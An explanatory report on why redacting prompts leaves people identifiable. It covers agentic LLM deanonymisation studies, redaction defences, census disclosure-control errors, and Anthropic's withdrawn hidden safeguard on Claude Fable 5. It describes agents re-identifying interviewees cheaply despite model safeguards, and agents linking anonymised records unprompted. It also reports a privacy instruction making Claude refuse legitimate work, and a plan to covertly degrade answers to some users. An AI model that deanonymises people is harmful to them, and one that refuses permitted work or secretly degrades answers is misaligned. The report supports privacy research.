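A redaction tool can remove most identifiers and still leave a high risk of identification. Suppose a text gives eight facts about a woman: her name, sex, marital status, citizenship, employment status, occupation, state and date of birth. She is a veterinarian in a state with 300 veterinarians, all of them employed citizens. Half are women, and half of those women are married.

| Tool | Removes | Leaves | People who fit | Chance of picking her |
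|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Name, sex, marital status, citizenship, employment status | Occupation, state, date of birth | Almost certainly one | About 99% |
| B | Name, date of birth | The other six details | About 75 | About 1.3% |

300 vets born over 40 years have about 14,600 possible birth dates, so the chance that another vet shares her birth date is only about 2%. Tool A would still rank first by leak rate, because it removes five of the eight details and tool B removes only two.

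### What the 12 tools left behind

Six of the 12 tools rely on named-entity recognition, often with added patterns. Another, TEM, randomly swaps words for similar ones. The other five give a language model one of two anonymization prompts. The table shows the percentage of people the attacker could still identify.

| Tool | Easy | Hard | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 100% | 98% | 32% |
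| Azure (entity recognition) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Textwash (entity recognition) | 39% | 55% | 32% |
| Presidio (entity recognition) | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Scrubadub (entity recognition) | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Anthropic's prompt | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

The average rises from 44% to 69% when people write identifiers in non-standard ways. In the easy texts, the tools usually caught the direct identifier, and most of the remaining risk came from combinations of indirect ones. In the hard texts, the entity-recognition tools often missed the direct identifier. Two employees behind the same gateway could therefore get very different protection if one types phone numbers in digits and the other spells them out.

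Redaction did little to hide implied details. It lowered the average from 32% to 28%, and two tools scored slightly worse than no redaction. Editing a text is unlikely to make its subject easier to identify, so those two results probably reflect chance in the attacker's guesses. With 100 texts, a difference of a few points between tools means little.

Azure had the lowest risk partly because it deleted a lot of harmless text. Krčo and colleagues measured this with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as more of the original wording survives. GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt kept much more of the text than Azure, but left 42% of people identifiable in the easy and hard texts combined, compared with Azure's 28%. GPT-4.1 also suits a gateway poorly, because the gateway would have to send the original prompt to OpenAI to hide it from another provider. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough for an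 organisation to run on its own computers, left 55% identifiable.

All these rates describe people who were almost unique before redaction, so they are weak evidence about the average prompt. But risk grows with the number of details in a text, and long conversations can contain many. When a text contained one direct identifier, TEM missed it 33% of the time. With five, it missed at least one 94% of the time, compared with the 86% (1 − 0.67⁵) expected if it missed each one independently.

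Krčo and colleagues also tested a more thorough method, in which one model guesses personal details from the text and another rewrites the text to prevent those guesses, repeating the cycle several times. With the full list of 15 identifiers that the benchmark uses, the method left 2% of people identifiable in the easy texts and 18% in the hard ones. With a random five of the 15, it left 44% and 64% identifiable. The method works well if someone can specify in advance what to hide, which is difficult for a gateway that handles every kind of request.

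Protection also depends on language. In easy texts, Presidio left 48% of people identifiable in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while Azure and GPT-4.1 were about as effective in all three. Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the benchmark with Malaysian census records, names and official numbers in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which is newer than the tools in the original test, left 18% of people identifiable in easy texts and 59% in hard ones in Malaysian English, and 42% and 83% in Malay. Presidio destroyed most of the text in Malay, with a BLEU score of 0.17 against 0.82 in Malaysian English, and still left 40% of people identifiable. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, leaving between 23% and 29% identifiable across the two languages and two prompts.

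### Agents that search for the person

RAT-Bench estimates how many people fit a description, but an attacker also has to find out who they are. A job and a birth date are of little use without a list of people to check them against. Investigators used to compile such lists by hand, but agents with web search can now do much of that work.

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had held with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the interviews with 125 scientists, found 24 that mentioned published work, and had an agent look for the publications. The agent found the right publication for six interviews. When the publication was a thesis with a single author, this identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes,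 and the models' safeguards did not reliably prevent it.

Some of these scientists had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Consent answers part of the objection. But the interview script for general workers, a separate and larger group, included a promise that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them, and a participant could easily take that to mean they would be anonymous.

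In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran a different agent on 33 of the scientists, chosen because they discussed their past research. The agent named 11 people and refused or gave no name in the other 22 cases. Lermen and colleagues checked each name by hand and judged nine to be correct, while two did not fit the transcript. The nine correct matches are an estimate because no public list of the true identities exists. Some of the 22 may have stayed unidentified because the model refused, and another model might not refuse.

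In the same study, the agent had a higher success rate with users of Hacker News, a technology forum. It correctly named 226 of 338 users, and 90% of the names it gave were right, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. Lermen and colleagues removed the links for the test, but people who publish their identity are probably less careful about what else they reveal.

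Most people in the Anthropic interviews were harder to identify. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) ran attacks on all 1,250 transcripts and verified 43 matches (3.4%). Scientists who describe a published project are unusually easy to identify because the publication carries their name.

Ordinary chatbot conversations can also reveal a user's identity after redaction. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, took 30 privacy-relevant ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people and masked names, email addresses and file paths. An agent that read all 30 together correctly named one member of the group by combining a rough location, an employer, a research topic and the timing of events. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but a chatbot's follow-up questions can lead users to reveal many such details, each harmless by itself.

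Agents sometimes make these links without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables, one of them anonymised, that had one person in common, and asked an ordinary analytical question. Claude 4.5 linked the two records in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's linking rate to 7%, while its task success fell from 97% to 92%. When the user instead named a target and asked for that person's record, the same instruction cut Claude's task success from 99% to 45%, because Claude also refused legitimate work.

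### Defences against a searching agent

The Anthropic transcripts are a poor test of defences because nobody can be sure who the speakers are. Wen and Li therefore created AgentDoxx, a set of 822 synthetic interviews about real people who had identified themselves in a Reddit question-and-answer forum. A language model wrote each interview from public information about the person, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. Thirty human evaluators could not tell these interviews from real Anthropic ones. They were right 49.3% of the time.

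The five best of the 15 attacking setups each identified 47% or 48% of the people. Much of this was due to search, but three models with freely downloadable weights identified between 15% and 28% without it, using what they had learned in training. These rates would be lower for the general population, because people who answer questions about themselves in public are easier to find than most.

An attacker does not need to check every name by hand either. For the six strongest setups with search, 89% to 97% of the names the model marked as high-confidence were correct.

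Wen and Li then tried six defences on 143 of the interviews, each of which at least one setup had already identified. The table shows five of the defences, with the average success rate of 12 attacking setups against each.

| Defence | People identified |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% |
| Masking with Presidio | 62.0% |
| Masking with Presidio, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
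| Deleting passages that a specially trained model marked as risky | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the attacking model to protect privacy | 21.6% |

Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters because it doesn't alter descriptions that contain no names. At least one attacker still identified 85.3% of the people.

False details worked better, but at least one attacker still identified 99 of the 143 people. Some models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, attributed this to a transcription error and still named the right person. False details can also lead an attacker to a real person who had nothing to do with the interview, which shifts the harm to that person.

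The privacy instruction scores best but is the least useful in practice, because an attacker writes the agent's instructions and can leave it out. Even with the instruction, 37% of the answers that withheld a name came from agents that had already found the name in their search.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) measures the trade-offs of stronger defences on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that an agent had already linked to a person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. The paper's own tool, AURA, first has a model with web search list the details that could identify the speaker. It then rewrites the text until a model can no longer infer them, notes which passages changed, and generates several replacements for those passages. It picks the version that reveals least, breaking ties in favour of the one that keeps the most useful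 content.

Li and colleagues measured usefulness by pairing facts about each speaker's background with facts about what they said, then checking how many of the 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover. The ranges for people identified cover the results from three attacking models.

| Method | Identified, of 53 | Fact pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
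| One rewrite with minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated guessing and rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with a list made for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strong noise (ε = 10) | 0 | 0% |
| Random word replacement, weak noise (ε = 140) | 4–10 | 59.3% |

AURA gives the best balance in this table, mostly because of the tailored list. With a fixed list of eight details, such as age and occupation, it left 3 to 14 people identifiable. RAT-Bench similarly found that repeated rewriting worked only when the tool was told what to look for.

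Losing about a quarter of the fact pairs may be acceptable in a published collection of interviews, where researchers mostly look for patterns across many people. It would be more damaging in a live prompt when the answer depends on one of the lost facts. AURA also has to give the original text to a model that searches the web. Even if an organisation ran the model itself, the search queries could reveal some of what the tool is meant to hide.

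### Recognising a regular user

A model provider has an advantage over a stranger with a search engine, because it may hold earlier conversations from the same person's account. Some services try to stop providers from linking a prompt to those conversations by forwarding it without the user's account or network address. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether the text alone is enough to identify the user.

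The researchers used two collections of real conversations, one from general chatbot users (WildChat) and one from programmers working with coding agents (SWE-Chat). They treated older conversations as the provider's records and matched recent ones to them by similarity. At a setting that wrongly matched 10% of the users who were not in the records, they correctly linked at least one conversation for about 50% to 75% of the programmers and up to 10% of the general users. Random guessing would have done so for at most 5% of the programmers and 1% of the general users.

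Only about 30 of the programmers were in both the older and the recent data, so the figure for them is rough. Programmers also tend to return to the same project, which may make their conversations easier to match even though Pham and colleagues removed file paths and project names.

Replacing identifiers with placeholders and smoothing out the user's writing style barely changed the results. These edits leave the subject of a conversation intact, and a user counts as identified if even one conversation is matched. The match leads to an account, which may not carry a real name.

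### Anonymous and pseudonymous data

These results affect which laws apply to a redacted prompt. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, which do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. Pseudonymous data lack direct identifiers, but someone with additional information can still connect them to a person, so the regulation applies. A gateway's table of originals and placeholders is additional information of this kind. As long as the organisation can restore the names, a prompt about PERSON_1 is still personal data in its hands.

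The position of the model provider, which does not have the table, is less clear. The EU's highest court ruled on a similar situation in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles failing banks, had sent pseudonymised shareholder comments to Deloitte without mentioning this in its privacy statement (PPC Land, *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data*). The court held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*).

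The Board still had to tell the shareholders who would receive their comments. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the EU's data protection board, explains that the duty to name recipients applied when the Board collected the comments, because it could identify the shareholders then. By the same reasoning, an organisation that collects personal data for use in prompts is not excused from disclosing the model provider just because a gateway masks the names.

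The draft also distinguishes companies that process data on someone else's behalf from those that decide for themselves what to do with it. If a provider only answers prompts on a customer's instructions, a prompt is personal data for the provider whenever the customer can identify PERSON_1. If the provider decides to use prompts for its own purposes, such as training, their status depends on whether the provider itself could identify the person. This makes the more restricted provider more likely to fall under the regulation, but it stops organisations from escaping their duties by handing the work to a contractor.

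These rules may still change. The public consultation on the draft guidelines ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*. Tar (2026) reported in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that governments were also negotiating an amendment under which pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual.

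Under the EDPB's test, whether someone can be identified depends on the means that an organisation is "reasonably likely" to use, including help from third parties. A search that costs a few dollars and takes minutes is harder to dismiss as unlikely than one that takes a skilled investigator several days. An organisation that judged its redacted text to be anonymous in 2023 might reach a different answer about the same text now.

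### Does redaction give a false sense of safety?

In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue that an imperfect privacy tool can be worse than none, because people who believe it protects them may share things they would otherwise have kept private. Ganesh and colleagues reviewed 31 research papers on protecting prompts and found that more than half did not discuss the limits of their own method. All 11 publicly available tools they examined promised protection for chatbot use in general.

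The argument is plausible, but Ganesh and colleagues do not test whether people with such a tool share more. They accept that redaction suits some users, and give the invented example of a non-native English speaker who wants help with casual emails without sending unnecessary identifying details. They consider redaction unsuitable for an employee who works with confidential documents.

Redaction still clearly reduces exposure to some threats. An engineer who reads about PERSON_1 in a log while fixing a fault won't learn who that is without deliberately investigating. A thief who searches stolen logs for a particular name or email address won't find it if the gateway masked it. Leaking some items, such as passwords and card numbers, does harm even if nobody knows whose they are, and removing them prevents that harm completely.

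Jathanna offers some evidence for this reply. In a trial of 100 queries, Claude tried to recover the original details from messages containing surrogates and recovered none. This is good protection against someone who has only the message. But a randomly chosen false name contains no information about the real one, so Claude had little evidence to infer it from, and the trial did not measure whether the rest of a message could identify the person.

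Cost also protects people in a large breach, at least for now. At Li's upper figure of $0.50 per attempt, trying all 1,250 Anthropic interviews would cost an attacker $625, while trying a million stolen prompts would cost $500,000. But an attacker could first use a cheaper model to pick out the most revealing prompts, and someone interested in a single person's conversations may need only a few attempts.

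Both sides of this argument usually assume that the user knows about the redaction. Someone who has never heard of the gateway can't become careless because of it, and may be more cautious than necessary. The gateway is most likely to reassure the people who installed it. Suppose an airline lets its managers discuss staff illnesses with an outside model because the gateway masks names. A manager asks how to support an employee, whom the redacted prompt describes as "PERSON_1, our only female captain in Bergen, who starts chemotherapy on Monday". Any colleague who reads the log will know who she is.

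## Census files altered to protect privacy

Long before chatbots existed, statistical agencies were altering personal details in data before release so that nobody could identify individuals, a practice they call disclosure control. The US Census Bureau has done this for decades, and one of its mistakes misled expert users for years.

In *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files*, Alexander, Davern and Stevenson (2010) found wrong ages, and possibly wrong sexes, for people aged 65 and over in public samples from the 2000 Census, the 2003–2006 American Community Survey (ACS), and the 2004–2009 files of an annual supplement to the Current Population Survey (CPS), which tracks employment.

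### What the edit was supposed to do

The Bureau publishes its results in two forms. Tables give counts, such as the number of women aged 65. Public-use microdata samples, or PUMS files, contain one anonymised record per person, so researchers can run their own calculations.

Researchers can easily see some of the protections in these files. The Bureau releases only a sample of the records, leaves out small areas, merges rare categories and caps very high incomes. Anyone who finds a capped income knows the real one was at least that high. Other protections leave no trace in the record. One of these, age perturbation, caused the errors. The Census Bureau's *Age Adjustments in the 2006 ACS Single-Year Public Use Microdata Sample* describes it as randomly adjusting the reported ages of some people. A false age is a surrogate, like the false cities in the question about Marta.

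When such changes are done well, they balance out. If some women of 65 become 67 and about as many women of 67 become 65, the counts stay right, and someone who knows a neighbour's exact age can't be sure they have found the neighbour's record. In the faulty files, the changes moved many more women out of age 65 than into it. Alexander and colleagues could not learn why, because the Bureau feared that explaining the mistake would weaken the privacy protection.

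### How published tables exposed the error

For the 2000 Census, Alexander and colleagues used the 5% public sample to estimate the number of people of each age and sex, then compared each estimate with the count in the Bureau's published tables, which came from a much larger set of records. Up to age 64, the two never differed by more than 1.5%. The gap jumped at 65, where the sample implied 895,052 women and the tables listed 1,079,328. The estimate was therefore 17% too low by the paper's own figures, although the paper puts the largest differences at 15%.

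The Census Bureau's *Sex Ratios in the 2003 through 2006 ACS* makes a similar comparison for the 2006 survey. The table below shows the figures for women.

| Age | Published table | Public sample | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62–64 | 4,179,658 | 4,170,440 | −0.2% |
| 65–66 | 2,382,333 | 2,176,246 | −8.7% |
| 67–69 | 3,146,519 | 3,305,076 | +5.0% |
| 70–74 | 4,730,629 | 4,739,463 | +0.2% |
| 75–79 | 4,323,137 | 4,301,794 | −0.5% |
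| 80–84 | 3,544,895 | 3,553,166 | +0.2% |
| 85 and over | 3,456,816 | 3,504,538 | +1.4% |
| All 65 and over | 21,584,329 | 21,580,283 | −0.02% |

The totals for women over 65 almost match, and so do those for men. Alexander and colleagues suspected that the edit had recorded some women as men, but these totals fit the Bureau's simpler explanation that only ages changed. They also support the paper's advice to treat everyone over 65 as a single group.

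Alexander and colleagues had no published totals to check the CPS against, so they judged whether its figures were plausible. Men die younger than women, so the number of men per 100 women should fall with age. In the published ACS figures, it fell from about 90 at ages 62–64 to about 87 at 65–66. In the CPS files from 2004 onwards, the number at 65–66 was much higher than the ACS figure, and in most years the difference was too large for sampling error to explain.

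This check was weaker and missed the problem in the 2003 file, which had looked normal to Alexander and colleagues. IPUMS's *Possibly Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the CPS ASEC PUMS Files*, a notice from a project that distributes census data to researchers, reports that the Bureau began altering CPS ages in August 2002 and that the problem affected the files from 2003 to 2010.

### What the false ages did to research

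Changing people's ages also distorts estimates of anything that varies with age. Suppose a sample includes 1,000 women aged 72, 10% of whom have jobs. If the edit also lists 100 women aged 66 as 72, and 30% of them have jobs, the file shows 130 workers among 1,100 women, or 11.8%. A researcher would overestimate employment at 72 by almost a fifth, even though the employment data are correct.

Alexander and colleagues found this pattern in the 2000 sample, which understated the share of 65-year-olds who were working or looking for work and substantially overstated that share for women aged 70 and older and for men over 75. To someone studying retirement, Americans would have seemed to leave work earlier and return to it later than they did.

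The error also distorted marriage rates. In the 2007 survey, which was free of the error, the share of women who were married fell steadily from age 60 to 75 as more of them became widows. In the 2006 file, the share was unusually low at 65 and unusually high at 68. If the edit had changed the ages of a random selection of 65-year-old women, those still listed as 65 would have had a normal marriage rate. The edit must have been more likely to change the ages of married women, so researchers could not repair the file just by giving more weight to the women still listed as 65.

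Thousands of researchers had used the files. Alexander and colleagues warned that the errors could also affect people who never opened the files, because government agencies use these samples to project Social Security spending and polling firms use them to weight their respondents.

The Bureau could have avoided the problem by grouping the ages of older people. It considered doing so before it released the 2000 files, but researchers objected. One wrote that "Aggregated age especially at older ages would be disastrous". The Bureau kept single years of age, which turned out to be unusable for people over 65. Grouped ages would have ruled out some studies, but researchers would have known which ones.

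### What the Bureau said and corrected

The Census Bureau did not document the error until Alexander and colleagues reported it. It added a note about the 2000 Census files in October 2008 and another about the ACS in April 2009. Most users would not have looked where the notes were, and a researcher studying retirement could reasonably have ignored them because they described odd ratios of men to women. The original ACS note, *Sex Ratios in the 2000 through 2006 ACS*, also warned about files from 2000 to 2002 that Alexander and colleagues found to be sound. The current version starts at 2003.

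At first the Bureau refused to replace the files, citing disclosure risks. It had already fixed the method for the 2007 survey, and in December 2009 it issued a corrected file for 2006. The Census Bureau's *Corrections and Enhancements to the 2003, 2004, 2005, and 2006 ACS* (2010) records that the Bureau replaced the other ACS files in November 2010. By then the false ages had affected other data fields. The new ages contradicted some veterans' recorded periods of service, so the Bureau changed those periods too, in fewer than 1,000 cases per file.

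The corrected files still do not contain everyone's true age. IPUMS's *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files* reports that almost every age of 65 or over changed in the new versions, which suggests that the Bureau generated the ages statistically. The new ages should give the right averages. IPUMS keeps the old ages beside the new ones in most files, so researchers can check whether earlier results hold. For the 1% samples of the 2000 Census, faulty record numbers made it impossible to match old and new records.

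The Bureau never corrected the 147 CPS files. It tested the effect on 2008 income and poverty figures, found nine statistically significant differences and judged them small. Leaving the files uncorrected is reasonable for users who need national poverty rates, but it does not help someone studying how work changes between the ages of 65 and 70. Researchers who need the true ages have to apply to use a secure data centre.

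In March 2010 a Census Bureau programme that publishes employment statistics told its users that the problem affected only public samples, not the underlying data (Census Bureau 2010). In the CPS, however, the altered ages were also in the internal files behind the Bureau's own reports, according to IPUMS. Comparing a CPS sample with CPS tables would therefore have revealed little, because both contained the same false ages.

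### Secret swapping and published noise

The full census tables contain edits too. From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau protected them mainly by record swapping, which meant exchanging the records of households that stood out in their neighbourhood with those of similar households elsewhere. If the Bureau swapped the record of the only Korean family on a rural block with that of a white family of the same size in the next county, the recorded population of both blocks stayed the same but their recorded racial make-up changed.

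The Census Bureau's *Comparing Differential Privacy With Older Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021) confirms that the share of households the Bureau swapped and the rules for matching them were "confidential by design". Users knew that swapping took place but could not calculate how much it affected their results.

For the 2020 census, by contrast, the Census Bureau (2021) announced the setting that controlled the amount of noise in the data used to draw voting districts, and promised to release the program's code. It said the new method, unlike swapping, allowed this openness without exposing protected data.

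The method rests on differential privacy, the framework that also inspired the random word replacement in LLM-Redactor. Let M be the procedure that turns confidential records into published statistics. M is differentially private if, for any two sets of records x and x′ that differ in one person, and any set E of possible results,

P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ E).

One person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so a result with a 10% chance of appearing without someone's record has at most an 11.1% chance with it. An observer learns almost nothing about that person from the result. The protection comes from random noise, so it still works when an attacker knows the method and the value of ε.

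The Bureau set ε at 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing, a total of 19.61. With ε at 17.14, e^ε is about 28 million, which is a very weak guarantee in the worst case. That ε covers all the statistics about people in the release, and the limit for any single count is much tighter. The guarantee is also based on a slightly looser variant of the inequality above. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) sets out both the variant and the basic definition. Critics could make these objections only because the Bureau had published the value of ε.

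Secrecy may not have been necessary for swapping either. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) shows that a random form of swapping similar to the 2010 method satisfies a version of differential privacy that allows some statistics to stay exact. An agency using such a method could in principle publish its swapping rate.

### Why analysts can allow for known noise

Suppose the noise in each block's count averages zero, has a standard deviation of 5 and is independent of the noise in other blocks. For a block of 40 people, the 95% margin of error is about ±10, or 25% of the population. For a town of 100 such blocks, the standard deviation is 5 × √100 = 50, so the margin is about ±98 on a population of 4,000, or 2.5%. An analyst can tell from these figures that the noise makes the count for a single block nearly useless but barely affects the town's total.

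Known noise can also be removed from some estimates. If researchers use a noisy count to predict something else, such as hospital visits, the noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In a simple regression, the estimated slope shrinks by the factor

λ = variance of true counts / (variance of true counts + variance of noise).

With variances of 75 and 25, λ is 0.75, so a measured slope of 0.6 implies a true slope of 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. Nobody could make this correction without knowing the variance of the noise. Users of the faulty age files didn't know that variance, how many ages were false, how far the Bureau had moved them or which people it had chosen.

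The 2020 figures are harder to correct than this suggests, because the Bureau processed the noisy counts before publishing them. Random noise can make a count negative, and the program removes negative results. Suppose the noise on a true count of zero is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The noise averages zero, but once negative results become zero, the average count is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 0.6. Empty categories therefore gain people who do not exist, and other categories lose people because state totals have to stay exact. The size of this bias depends on the true counts, which are secret. Analysts can avoid it by using the noisy counts from before this step, which the Bureau has also released, but they then have to model much larger random errors themselves.

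### Did the 2020 noise do too much harm?

People who work with small areas had good reason to object. The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* describes significant distortions in early test files, in both small-area counts and figures on race. Some users asked for almost perfect accuracy in every block.

The Bureau made some of the changes users wanted. In 2021 it raised ε from the 12.2 of its April test files to 19.61, and put most of the extra accuracy into population and race counts for areas larger than a block. It also adjusted the processing step after users complained that errors differed between large and small places and between diverse and uniform ones. It aimed to keep the share of the largest racial or ethnic group within five percentage points of the true figure at least 95% of the time in places with at least 500 people. It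 refused to make block counts nearly exact because that would have left people unprotected.

A more basic objection is that the Bureau did not need the new method. The Bureau adopted it after its own researchers used the published 2010 tables to reconstruct individual records and match some of them to named people. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* argues that the Bureau's way of measuring privacy is too pessimistic because it counts inferences that statistics are meant to allow as breaches. If a table shows that everyone on a block is white, a reader can infer a resident's race even if that resident did not fill in the form.

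In reply, the Bureau points out that about 57% of people in the 2010 Census were the only person on their block with their combination of sex, age, race and ethnicity. It also tested the older methods, and found that swapping 5% of households gave about as little protection as the 2010 tables. Much more aggressive swapping significantly distorted population and race figures but had essentially no effect on re-identification. Under the 1980 suppression rules, which leave risky tables blank, more than 80% of the small areas would have had no data in two of the main redistricting tables. These tests support the Bureau if its measure of re-identification is sound, which is disputed.

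*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau’s Privacy Protection* (2023), an independent study, compared the two methods on 2010 data and found the new method about as accurate as swapping. The errors from either method could be substantial in places with few people, so some of the errors that users noticed in 2020 had probably been present in earlier censuses too. Users could measure the new errors before the census figures came out because the Bureau had run the new method on 2010 data and published the results for comparison.

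On 4 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned "noise infusion" in its statistics. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that the Bureau's leaders interpret this as covering swapping, differential privacy and random perturbation, which would include changing people's ages. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that officials conceded in August that they would have to stop publishing some data, and that one said small populations were the hardest to protect. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), a guide from an association of data users, describes an indefinite delay to the ACS. The ban rules out both hidden edits and the noise that the Bureau had disclosed, and small communities may get blank tables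 instead of inaccurate ones.

### How far the comparison with prompts goes

The retirement researcher and the user who asked about Porto and Lyon both received plausible results based on false details. Both could easily blame something else, such as older people's behaviour or the model's poor geography. Expertise did not protect the researchers, because nothing in a single record showed that the age was false. Someone could see the error only by adding up many records and comparing the sum with a published total.

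A chatbot user usually has no such total to check an answer against. Like Alexander and colleagues with the CPS, the user can only judge whether an answer looks plausible, so a plausible false answer can go unnoticed. Thousands of researchers used the same census files, so one careful team could find the problem for all of them. Chatbot prompts differ, and often only one person reads the reply. An organisation could partly make up for this by sending test questions with known answers through its gateway, with redaction on and off, but an ordinary employee can't switch redaction off.

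Publishing the amount of noise would help a chatbot user much less than it helps a census analyst. Analysts study groups, and random errors tend to cancel out across many people. A chatbot user asking about one surgery or journey needs that one answer to be right. If the developer disclosed that its software replaces 2% of words, the user would still not know whether the drug name was one of them.

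The Bureau had a reason for secrecy that most middleware lacks. It was hiding people's real ages from the public, so telling the public which ages it had changed would have undone the protection. Middleware hides details from the model's provider, so it can safely show every edit to the user who typed those details.

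## Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic built the hidden safeguard in its model Claude Fable 5 to prevent misuse, not to protect privacy. The case is still relevant to redaction because Anthropic planned to alter prompts without telling users, then dropped the plan and explained why. Like the Census Bureau, Anthropic had a reason for secrecy, since the safeguard was meant to restrict some of the users themselves.

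### What the safeguard did

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document that sets out a model's test results, risks and safeguards. A small group of vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

Willison (2026) quoted the card's original wording a day later. In it, Anthropic announced measures to make Fable 5 less effective on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Its examples were pretraining pipelines (software for the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many computers, and AI chip design.

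Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* includes a longer quotation that gives the safeguard's purpose. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers, whose systems might be as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical restriction would also affect customers willing to ignore the terms.

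The card named three methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors change the model's internal calculations while it works, to push its output in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of its parameters or a small add-on.

Only the first of these resembles silent redaction. The list began with "such as", so its items were examples, and the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the original safeguard only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic ever edited a customer's prompt.

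It is also unclear how much worse the answers became. Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. Anthropic reports that the launched version did not increase signs of distress, but those signs do not measure answer quality.

Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent as much traffic as the average customer, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). AI developers probably send far more than the average customer, so the real share was probably lower, though still much higher than 0.03%.

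Fable 5's other new safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's outputs to train another). Unlike the hidden safeguard, in Anthropic's own apps they passed a flagged request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

| Safeguard | Who answered a flagged request | What an app user was told |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Opus 4.8 | That Opus 4.8 had answered |
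| Frontier model development, at launch | Fable 5, made less effective | Nothing |
| Frontier model development, revised | Opus 4.8 | That Opus 4.8 had answered |

### Reversed within two days

On launch day, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) drew attention to the passage. Researchers, developers and policy experts began to protest within hours.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 10 June 2026) reports that Anthropic had decided to make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". On 11 June Anthropic announced on its developer account that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, starting that week. Anthropic revised the system card the same day and noted the change in its changelog.

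Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that access to both models stopped on 12 June for an unrelated reason, a US export-control directive. Both were back by 1 July, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

Some press accounts confuse the hidden safeguard with the visible ones. Fable 5 answered the affected requests itself, and critics learned of the restriction from the system card, but Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes the model as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser one and the restriction as missing from the documentation. WinBuzzer (2026) presents the reversal as making the fallback for suspected distillation visible, but Anthropic had promised from the start to tell users about that fallback. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier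 AI Development Tasks*, dated 27 November, describes the hidden version as if it were still in force, more than five months after Anthropic withdrew it.

### Why Anthropic chose to hide it

In its announcement, reproduced in a second post by Willison (2026), Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible safeguard because each notice shows them what it catches. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, "which takes time to get right". It said an invisible one can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release the model quickly "with very few false positives" (harmless requests flagged by mistake).

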